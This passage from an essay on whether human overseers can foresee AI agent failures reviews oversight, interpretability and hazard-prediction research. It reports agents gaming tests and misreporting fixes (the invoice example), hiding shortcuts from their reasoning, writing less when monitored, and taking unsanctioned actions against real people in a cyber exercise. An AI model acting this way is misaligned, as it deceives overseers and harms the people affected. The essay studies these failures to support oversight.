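| 2:13 | Reasoning: "I'll return the expected total for the test invoice." | The test will pass and the fault will remain |
| 2:14 | Action: the agent adds this special case, and every test passes | The agent will report a repair it has not made |
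| 2:15 | Message: "The rounding fault is fixed." | Customers will get wrong invoices |
| 3:00 | The shop sends the invoices | Too late |

The sign at 2:01 is weak because making the tests pass would fix the fault if the tests cover it. The developer can find out whether they do by checking if any test uses an invoice with several items. The line at 2:13 is close to proof. A developer who reads it straight away has one minute to act before the agent edits the code, two before the false report and 47 before the invoices go out. Someone who reads only the final message still has 45 minutes before the invoices go out, but no reason to suspect a problem.

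The earlier signs also occur in runs that go well. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), people marked the steps that contributed to failed runs, including tool errors that the agent mishandled. They did not mark an agent's first failed attempt, which they regarded as legitimate exploration. Suppose an agent fails on 50 of 1,000 tasks, and three failed attempts in a row occur in 30 of the 50 failed runs and 190 of the 950 successful ones. If an overseer stops the agent whenever it fails three times in a row, about one in seven of the stopped runs would have ended in failure.

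### Can readers tell which steps matter?

The assumption at 2:03 is dangerous if the agent's later work relies on it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can see this kind of dependence. They used reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving 15 school mathematics problems.

The researchers chose a target sentence in the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. If the new version had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target. They turned off the model's random choice of words, so only the deletion could have caused the change.

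Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to the target sentence and chose which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. Guessing would score 25%. As a hint, they also saw the start of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion.

Participants scored 29% on average, with individual scores ranging from 12% to 48%. Frequent AI users did no better than people who rarely used AI, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the shared answer was right 40% of the time.

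One problem concerned a man who runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to discuss what to find first. The natural choice is the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 meters, but the model could produce the target sentence without it, presumably because the problem itself gave the distance.

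That example also shows why the test may be too harsh for judging overseers. Deleting the sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the new sentence looks as harmless as the one it replaced. An overseer needs to know whether a step affects the outcome, and many steps that change the next sentence probably don't. The models also solved all the problems, so there were no failures to foresee.

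People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. Some models' reasoning may therefore be easier to follow than others', although each figure comes from only about half of the 50 questions. Both models date from 2025, and nobody has shown that the result holds for current agents' reasoning.

A reader who fails this test can still make good forecasts. The developer with the invoices doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led the agent to write the line at 2:13, because that line describes what the agent is about to do. Levy and colleagues' result matters more for the line at 2:03, where a reader has to judge whether a casual assumption will affect the rest of the run.

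### Finding the wrong turn afterwards

Researchers who build tests of automated debugging tools need people to mark where failed runs went wrong. These annotators have time to read the whole transcript and already know the run failed, so their task is easier than an overseer's.

Experienced developers sometimes disagree about where a failed run went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems independently marked failed runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive. They then discussed the cases until they all agreed, but an overseer watching a live run has no time for that.

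Agreement on which error was decisive depends heavily on the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people mark that error in each failed run. Their agreement was 0.91 on a similar scale for the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench. For the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, all three chose different steps in 24 of 110 runs. Customer-service agents work under written rules, so a broken rule is probably easy to point to. A bad software repair can result from several poor decisions that each looked reasonable.

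Both figures may overstate how well people would agree unaided, because a model's preliminary labels and details of the failure helped the annotators. But the standard for agreement is strict, since two people who mark neighboring steps count as disagreeing even though either choice might have led an overseer to stop the agent in time.

Some of the disagreement arises because annotators must choose a single step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) told its annotators to choose the most serious mistake if there were several, and to allow for some subjectivity. In the invoice run, one person might choose the misread goal at 2:01, another the unchecked assumption at 2:03 and a third the shortcut at 2:13. All three choices would be reasonable, but the first would have given the developer twelve more minutes than the third.

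These labels cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often successful runs contain similar mistakes. An agent may misread its goal, then reread the instruction and correct itself. People who study only failures will therefore tend to overestimate how often early mistakes lead to failure.

### Watching an agent live

Most overseers are doing other work while the agent runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Most thought agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Overseers often can't read everything, because an agent's reasoning on a hard task can run to tens of thousands of words, and 30,000 words takes two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

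*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent during configuration and planning, before it starts work. For example, a developer can deny the agent access to the live database. The paper also found that developers go on to check the agent's work, and that they rely on improvised rules of thumb.

People also don't always notice when they have stopped paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. The participants could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards, but often hadn't recognized these lapses at the time. If that is common, asking overseers whether they are still watching closely will not reveal much.

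Better displays can make supervision more comfortable without clearly making it more effective. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, and 14 of 16 users preferred it to the alternative. On average, users expected to comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents. But their confidence in steering the agents barely changed, and their ratings of how well their interventions redirected the agents rose only from 3.94 to 4.13. One user who preferred the alternative reported "not thinking as hard" with the new tool. A study of 16 people could have missed a real improvement. But if users took on more agents without getting better at intervening, some agents would probably get less attention.

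Many coding agents can also ask for permission before they act, which gives the user a chance to stop a bad action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suggests that manual review can become habitual, and used the figure to support letting the agent act without a person's approval each time. It reports that this "auto mode" did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

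A careful user can have a high approval rate. Suppose 1% of requests would cause harm. A skilled user who refused all of those, plus another 2% that were harmless, would approve 97%. A user who refused 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only 3 in 100 harmful actions. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would have to know which of the approved and refused actions were harmful.

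### Do experienced users interrupt earlier?

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, but the published rates don't show that they interrupt earlier. Blockchain News, summarizing a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.

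More experienced users also gave the agent more control. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work and stepping in when something seems unusual.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate could be a sign of skill, since they may have learned which entries in a transcript mean trouble. But a new user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user who has switched approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. The higher rate may therefore reflect a different way of stopping the agent. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who found it frustrating may have quit long before their 750th session.

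Even the growth in automatic approval may not reflect what people learned about the agent's reliability. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, notes that Claude Code requires approval for every action by default. Some users may have switched to automatic approval because they had never liked that default.

An interruption rate also doesn't show whether overseers anticipated errors or detected them afterward. Two developers could each interrupt 9 turns in 100, one after reading a faulty plan and the other after seeing the damaged file. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know when each interruption and error occurred, and to estimate what would have happened without the interruption.

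Users often have little time to interrupt an agent. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the same study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Most users will see the result of a short turn before they have read the reasoning, and although they have time to step in during a long turn, they may have stopped watching.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

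The invoice run was easy to forecast at 2:13 because the agent wrote down its intention. Models don't always write down their intentions, and training can make them do so less often.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only for admissions in the reasoning could have found at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

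An overseer who had learned to watch the reasoning for words related to cheating would also have got a false impression of progress. Those words became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, according to further figures from Google's safety report on the model quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that applied the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But the run was small and not part of any released model, so the percentages don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon omits its shortcuts in ordinary work. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

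An omission matters more when the action itself does the harm. If the agent with the invoices had not written the line at 2:13, the developer could still have seen the special case in the code at 2:14 and stopped the invoices. But if the agent had been about to delete a database, that line might have been the only warning. An overseer who expects shortcuts the agent doesn't mention should read the actions as well as the reasoning, and require approval for actions that nobody can undo.

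Models also need to write out less of their working than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to an article on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.

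A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning can also make more mistakes without any warning in the text, though researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into words. Unlike a model solving a self-contained mathematics problem, an agent that has to open files and run programs still leaves a record of those actions.

Agents that know they are monitored may leave overseers less reasoning to read. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning in tests when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. The monitor in this research is usually another AI model, and people read the same evidence far more slowly, so the findings probably understate the difficulty for human overseers.

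### When a model suspects a test

In 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, overseers who learn from recorded tests will expect too few failures in real work. Recorded tests would then be what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment.

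A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, the institute gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

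In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

The agent wrote this unchecked assumption in plain words before the harm occurred. An overseer who reads that the people on the other end are probably not real doesn't need to understand the technical work to see what will happen if that is wrong. She may also be able to find out quickly whether they are real by asking whoever set up the task.

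Correcting the assumption might not have been enough, though. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Its belief that the people were simulated may therefore not have caused its actions, just as the sentence about 60 meters did not produce the action that seemed to follow from it. An overseer who reads such a justification would do better to stop the run than to correct the agent and let it continue.

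## Do displays of a model's internal activity help people predict its failures?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what an overseer most needs to know, but the model still has to compute each action before taking it. An interpretability display shows some of this computation in a form people can read. If signs of a mistake appear there before they appear in the transcript, the display could give an overseer earlier warning.

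Researchers have tested displays mainly by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input. In a typical experiment, only some participants see the display, and all of them then make such predictions. If those who saw the display predict better, they have learned something about the model from it.

The controlled studies date from 2018 to 2022, and most used small models that sort images, sentences or records into categories. Some of the explanations they tested weren't based on the model's internal activity. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with the displays that researchers now use on language models.

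### Predicting outputs and predicting errors

Suppose a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 95 out of 100 right. Someone who reads each review and predicts every time that the program will sort it correctly will be right about 95 of the reviews but will foresee none of the program's five errors.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that someone who always predicts the right answer scores only 50%. If there are two possible answers and the person knows which is right, predicting the output is the same as predicting whether the model will err. Someone who doesn't know the right answer may predict the output perfectly and still have no idea whether it is a mistake. People can also anticipate errors without being able to predict the output, as with the pilots who seemed to know when to expect trouble from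 the automation but couldn't fully explain it.

Errors are also far more common in a balanced test than in real work, as they are in a training set of recorded failures. A good score on the test therefore doesn't rule out frequent false alarms on the job.

### Explanations that rarely helped

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether one small neural network would classify a film review as positive, and whether another would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They made some predictions before seeing explanations and some afterwards.

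The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME varies an input many times, records how the output changes, and lists a few features of the input with their estimated influence on the output. The prototype method shows the stored example that, by the model's own measure, is most similar to the new input. This method requires a specially built model, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

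In a study by Hase and Bansal, students predicted 63% of model outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes before seeing explanations. Explanations from a method called LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). Prototype explanations raised accuracy by 10 points (1 to 18) when students saw the model's output for one input and had to predict its output for an altered version. No other type of explanation clearly helped, and neither did showing several types together. The study made 20 overlapping comparisons, so chance could have produced one result as strong as these.

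Neither gain shows that students got better at predicting errors. They couldn't tell from a record whether the person actually earned more than $50,000, and the test with altered inputs measured whether they could predict a change in the output, regardless of whether the output was right.

An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do. In one example, the model classed a review containing the phrase "a bittersweet film" as positive, and one method explained this with the rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are classed as positive. An altered version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and students couldn't use it to predict the model's output.

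Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The combined explanation was among the highest rated but raised students' accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. Likewise, drivers in one simulator study were most satisfied with the display that led them to anticipate traffic events the least.

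Explanations can also make people worse at predicting a model's errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online workers images that a classifier had mislabeled. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong one from five options. Some also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. In the first experiment, workers with heatmaps correctly identified the classifier's label 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those without. In a second experiment, which kept the two groups of workers separate, the figures were 63% and 73%.

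The heatmaps did the most harm when the classifier had confused similar-looking things or relied on the background. Four of the five options were random labels, so a worker without heatmaps could often just choose the thing that looked most like the picture. The heatmaps may have distracted workers from that strategy. The workers already knew that the classifier had failed, so the experiment tested whether they could identify the error, not whether they could predict it.

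### When a heatmap did help

The best evidence that a display can teach people to anticipate errors comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 online participants and gave each one a single kind of display, so earlier practice without that display could not explain any improvement. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images. They did this three times, and saw heatmaps only while studying.

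The researchers compared six heatmap methods on three tasks. The table shows the average accuracy of participants' predictions with two of these methods, with no heatmap, and with a heatmap unrelated to the classifier.

| What participants saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated heatmap | 59% | 77% | 56% |
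| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74% | 85% | 56% |

The researchers had deliberately trained the husky and wolf classifier on biased images, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The heatmaps let participants see this. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, and most people can probably tell a husky from a wolf, so predicting the outputs was close to predicting the errors. Participants could also predict the outputs without seeing the heatmaps, so they had learned something they could apply to new images.

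That lesson was unusually simple. None of the six heatmap methods significantly improved predictions on the foxes, which the researchers had chosen to test whether people could understand an ordinary classifier's mistakes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on but not what it detects there. Knowing that it relies on a fox's ears doesn't help much if the person can't tell which ear shape leads to which answer. They found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This fits their explanation, but with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

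*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) that examined whether explanations help people predict both the responses and the failures of a model that answers questions about images. Highlighting parts of the image didn't help people predict what the model would do.

### Flaws nobody has thought of

The husky classifier had learned a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. An overseer who already suspects a cue can check for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also reveal cues that people don't suspect.

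Researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers had planted a cue that some of the classifiers relied on, and they warned only some participants that such cues might be present.

Without the warning, people who saw no explanation gave the flawed classifiers a median rating of 4. Those who saw any of three kinds of explanation gave them a median of 3, the middle of the scale, so the explanations made people less enthusiastic but didn't lead them to reject the classifiers. One kind, a list of the training images that most influenced the output, also lowered the median rating of sound classifiers to 3.

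With the warning, only TCAV led people to reject the flawed classifiers, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model's outputs depend on a concept the user chooses. For example, a user can find out whether an X-ray model relies on a hospital's printed tag only if they think to test the tag.

The same paper's analysis of X-ray models suggests that the husky heatmaps worked, even though nobody had told participants about the background, because every photograph of a husky has a background to highlight. The heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues produced for X-rays without the tag gave little sign that the model depended on it. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it, which could cause a false alarm.

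An overseer therefore needs to study examples that contain whatever triggers the failure. If an agent fails only when a task mentions both a test database and a live one, a display of its activity on other tasks may look normal.

### Splitting activity into features

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change as the token passes through the model's layers. People can't interpret these numbers directly. One way to make sense of them is to split them into features, each of which ideally corresponds to a single recognizable concept.

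In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a small language model that sorts news articles into four topics. They recorded the 768 activations for each token at one layer. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild those activations using 6,144 units, of which only eight could be active for any token. This limit encourages each unit to represent something specific. One unit responded to sports statistics, which a person could discover by reading the passages that activated it most strongly.

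Their tool, SAEfarer, can rank features by how often the classifier was wrong on the articles that activated them. A feature near the top is a candidate failure pattern. If a feature is active on 40 articles and the classifier gets 20 wrong and 20 right, its error ratio is 1.0, which is above the 0.5 threshold that Stringham and colleagues used for patterns worth teaching.

An agent's features could give overseers a warning before the agent acts. Suppose the developer who asked the agent to clear old test records had a display of its features, and one labeled "live customer data" was strongly active while the agent wrote its plan. The only sign of the misreading in the plan itself was the missing word "test", which is easy to overlook. The feature would have drawn her attention to the misreading 28 minutes before the deletion.

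Published examples tend to involve detecting failures rather than predicting them. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a model that was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95, when the right answer is 88. Their method picked out features related to incorrect answers in number puzzles, but only after the model had answered, because it averages activations over a whole turn. In a longer task, an overseer could still use a signal like this at the end of one turn to catch a mistake before the agent acts on it in the next.

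Averaging also reduces how much a person has to read. If eight features are active on each of 500 tokens, an ordinary display shows 4,000 activations, while an averaged one shows eight. But averaging loses some detail. When a language model had to pick out a turn from among ten using the turn's features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

### Training a probe

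A probe is a small program that estimates from a model's activations whether the model is in a particular state. Developers collect examples in which they know the state was present or absent, and train the probe to tell them apart. A common type calculates

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 2, the probe gives a probability of 88%, and if it is −2, the probability is 12%.

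The agent that deleted PocketOS's database later wrote that it had guessed. If that was true, a probe trained to recognize guessing might have given a high reading before the agent sent the deletion command. A person watching the reading would have had almost no time to act, but a program could have paused the agent and alerted someone to check.

Like TCAV, a probe requires somebody to first choose which state to look for and find examples of it. A probe trained to detect guessing may therefore miss an agent that is wrong but certain.

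### Translating activity into words

Newer tools describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences, without requiring anyone to choose a concept in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, which pushes the first to include useful information.

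Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to look for problems and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Detecting such a belief could help overseers anticipate a harmful action. In a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If another agent believed the same thing without writing it, translating its activations might reveal the belief before the agent attacked a real system.

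A related tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Suppose a model is asked to schedule a delivery for two days after a Thursday order, and it doesn't write out its steps. If the lens shows "Friday" as the order day, an overseer could predict that the model will give the wrong delivery date.

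A fluent translation can still be false. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for matching what the model is doing, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. An overseer watching a live run would rarely have time to do that.

### Labels that fit only the obvious cases

Features have a similar problem, because a language model usually writes their labels from the passages that activate each feature most strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined 60 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B that had missed sentences in Serbian. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. A person who checked those examples would have thought the label was accurate, but it didn't reliably describe what the feature did elsewhere. The researchers chose these features for their misses, so the result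 doesn't show how common the problem is.

A feature labeled "deleting customer data" could stay inactive when the instructions are in another language. An overseer would then be wrongly reassured, much as drivers could overlook a pedestrian when the car's display drew no box around them.

Even specialists find faulty labels hard to diagnose. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts sorted features into five diagnostic categories. Their choices scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a program extended each expert's choices to features the expert hadn't examined, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.29. The researcher who supplied the reference answers had consulted a language model's reasoning, so some of the experts' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

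Five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer had similar difficulties. Kerrigan and colleagues gave the students, who all knew sparse autoencoders, half an hour to explore the news classifier. They liked the tool and found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected when students typed in their own examples. Some features with high error rates seemed to involve articles that anyone might misclassify, and students couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the classifier or the supposedly correct label was wrong.

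The study was about usability, so the students didn't predict the classifier's errors on new articles. It is a rare recent example of people other than a tool's developers using such a display to look for errors. No published study has tested whether features, probe readings or translated activations make overseers better at forecasting a language model's failures.

### A good monitor may not make a better overseer

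Most evaluations of these tools don't test them with people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that AI agents with access to translated activations were better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Der and colleagues had a language model judge their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) separately assess whether features make sense to people, reflect how the model works, and are useful for influencing or understanding its behavior. A feature could meet any one of these criteria without helping an overseer decide which run to stop.

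The older experiments give a reason for caution. Colin and colleagues measured how much each heatmap helped people, and used a standard automatic measure to score how faithfully it reflected the classifier. The more faithful heatmaps were no more helpful, and some of the most faithful were among the least helpful.

Developers have moved toward tools with immediate practical uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one motive was models' growing ability to reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

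Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behavior, a longer-range forecast than an overseer makes about a single run.

A monitor can be useful even if nobody learns anything from it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are going to fail, and a monitor flags 8 of those and 20 of the others. A company that pauses every flagged run will stop 8 failures and interrupt 20 harmless runs. Now suppose an overseer reads a translation of the model's internal activity for each of the 28 flagged runs. She dismisses 15 of the harmless ones but lets 3 of the failures continue. The company now interrupts 5 harmless runs instead of 20, but it stops only 5 failures instead of 8.

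Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a failure is. It is also unclear how much the translation helped, because another overseer might have made the same choices from the transcript alone. The monitor's own hit rate would be 80% either way.

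## How could the skill be measured?

An overseer's decision to intervene depends on more than her forecast, so researchers who want to measure anticipation have to record the forecast separately, before she can do anything to change the outcome. Researchers who study operators and drivers do this by stopping the action and asking people what will happen next.

### Freezing a simulation

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation without notice, blanks the displays, and asks the operator about the current situation and what will happen next. A pilot might have to say where the nearby aircraft are and which will soon be too close. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record.

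Critics object that freezing the simulation disrupts the task and that the answers depend heavily on memory. The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the task running. Operators get a signal that a question is waiting and accept the question when they are ready. A delay in accepting suggests a heavy workload, and a slow answer suggests poor awareness. Sarter and Woods also left the simulation running when they asked pilots which mode indications to expect.

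*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and found 38 measurement tools, most with little evidence of how well they work. SAGAT had some of the strongest evidence, though people found it awkward to use. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that having to freeze a simulation limits SAGAT's use in real settings. This is much less of a problem with language models, because a researcher can stop a recorded run at any point.

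A high score on a situation awareness test doesn't guarantee good work. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. General questions about a situation may also reveal little about whether an overseer can anticipate failures. An overseer could correctly say which file an agent is editing and which it will open next without suspecting that the edit is wrong.

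### "What happens next?"

Since 2002, learner drivers in the UK have had to take a hazard perception test, in which they watch videos and press a button when they see a hazard developing. Earlier presses within a set window earn more points. Crundall points out in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* that the time of a press also depends on how dangerous the driver considers the event and how sure they want to be before responding. A driver who presses for an unrelated reason can still get full marks.

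A hazard prediction test avoids these problems. The video cuts to black just before the hazard, and the driver says what the hazard is, where it is and what will happen next. The screen has to go black because a frozen final frame gives everyone time to search for the cue. Experienced drivers outperformed novices when the screen went black but not when the last frame stayed visible.

Crundall compared novice and experienced drivers in three experiments. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) used the same three questions in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*. More recently, in *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues had drivers choose from four possible outcomes.

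| Test | Drivers | Novices' score | Experienced drivers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crundall, first experiment | 30 | 54% | 78% |
| Crundall, second experiment | 42 | 70% | 80% |
| Crundall, third experiment | 30 | 60% | 82% |
| Wu and colleagues | 101 | 57% | 78% |
| Ventsislavova and colleagues | 106 | 48% | 73% or 78% (the paper gives both) |

The gap between novice and experienced drivers appears every time, but experience may not explain all of it. In the Chinese study, the novices were 19 to 27 years old and the experienced drivers 25 to 45. Driving experience accounted for 45% of the variation in scores, but only 9% after Wu and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education. The Czech researchers chose their videos partly because those videos had separated the two groups in a pilot study, so the gap may be smaller for the hazards drivers usually meet.

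In Crundall's second experiment, accuracy also fell as lead time increased. Drivers scored 88% when the video stopped immediately before the hazard, 79% when it stopped about 0.8 seconds earlier, and 57% when it stopped about 1.25 seconds earlier. Experienced drivers outscored novices at all three points but were no more confident, so confidence ratings alone would not have revealed who was better.

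It is less clear whether prediction scores identify safer drivers. According to Austroads' *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety*, drivers who need several attempts to pass a hazard perception test are more likely to crash. But in the Czech prediction test, drivers who had been in a collision scored 65% and other drivers scored 64%. In the version that timed button presses, drivers who had been in a collision did worse. Perhaps collisions depend more on what drivers do about a hazard than on whether they foresee it. The evidence for this is weak, because only 34 of the drivers who took the prediction test reported a collision, and the researchers did not ask who was at fault.

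These tests also reveal little about false alarms. Every Czech video contained a hazard, and the drivers knew it. Crundall included some videos without hazards to discourage guessing, but scored accuracy only on the videos with hazards. In *An online hazard prediction test*, drivers first had to say whether there was a hazard at all, which is closer to what an overseer needs to do. This made it possible to separate drivers' ability to recognize hazards from their general willingness to report them.

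### A version for language models

Suppose a company wants to know whether its developers can anticipate a coding agent's failures. It could record the agent working on several hundred tasks in disposable copies of its systems and let every run finish without intervention. Reviewers who won't take the test would need to agree on what counts as a failure, then mark which runs failed, how, and when each failure began.

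The researchers would stop each recording at a point chosen in advance, such as after the agent's plan or after its fifth action. They shouldn't stop just before each failure, because successful runs have no equivalent moment and participants might learn to tell the two kinds of run apart by where the recording stops. If a failure has already begun by the stopping point, recognizing it is detection rather than anticipation, and the researchers should score it separately.

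At each stop, the participant would answer three questions:

1. What is the probability that this run will fail?
2. If it fails, what kind of failure will it be?
3. If it fails, will that happen at the next action, within ten actions or later?

The second question identifies people who predict failure for the wrong reason. A developer who expects the agent to delete data may assign a high probability of failure to a run that fails because the agent invents a test result. Her forecast would score well, but she would have protected the database and accepted the false result. The researchers could compare how often she names the right kind of failure with how often she would be right if she always named the most common kind.

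Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. *Assessing hazard prediction and risk calibration skills*, a study of e-scooter riders, reports that multiple-choice answers also distinguish experienced from inexperienced drivers better than open answers do. But the wrong options must be plausible. Ventsislavova and colleagues had nine experts try their questions and then revised the options for 29 of 31 videos. In questions about an AI agent, failures from other runs of the same task would make good wrong options.

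Whether to hide the transcript at each stop depends on the job. Unlike a driver, who has to react in real time, a developer can often pause an agent and reread its plan. A test of oversight with pauses should leave the transcript visible and limit the time. To test live monitoring, researchers could show the text at the speed the agent produced it and hide it at each stop. Comparing the two versions would show how much a pause helps.

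Each participant should see each run only once, since seeing it stopped early would help them if they saw it again with a later stopping point. Crundall solved this by rotating the stopping points, so that one driver saw the early version of a video and another saw the late version.

Asking participants about failure also prompts them to think about it, and overseers get no such prompt at work. A second part of the test could therefore play the recordings without questions and let participants warn of a failure at any point. This would show whether they anticipate failures unprompted, and how early.

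### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

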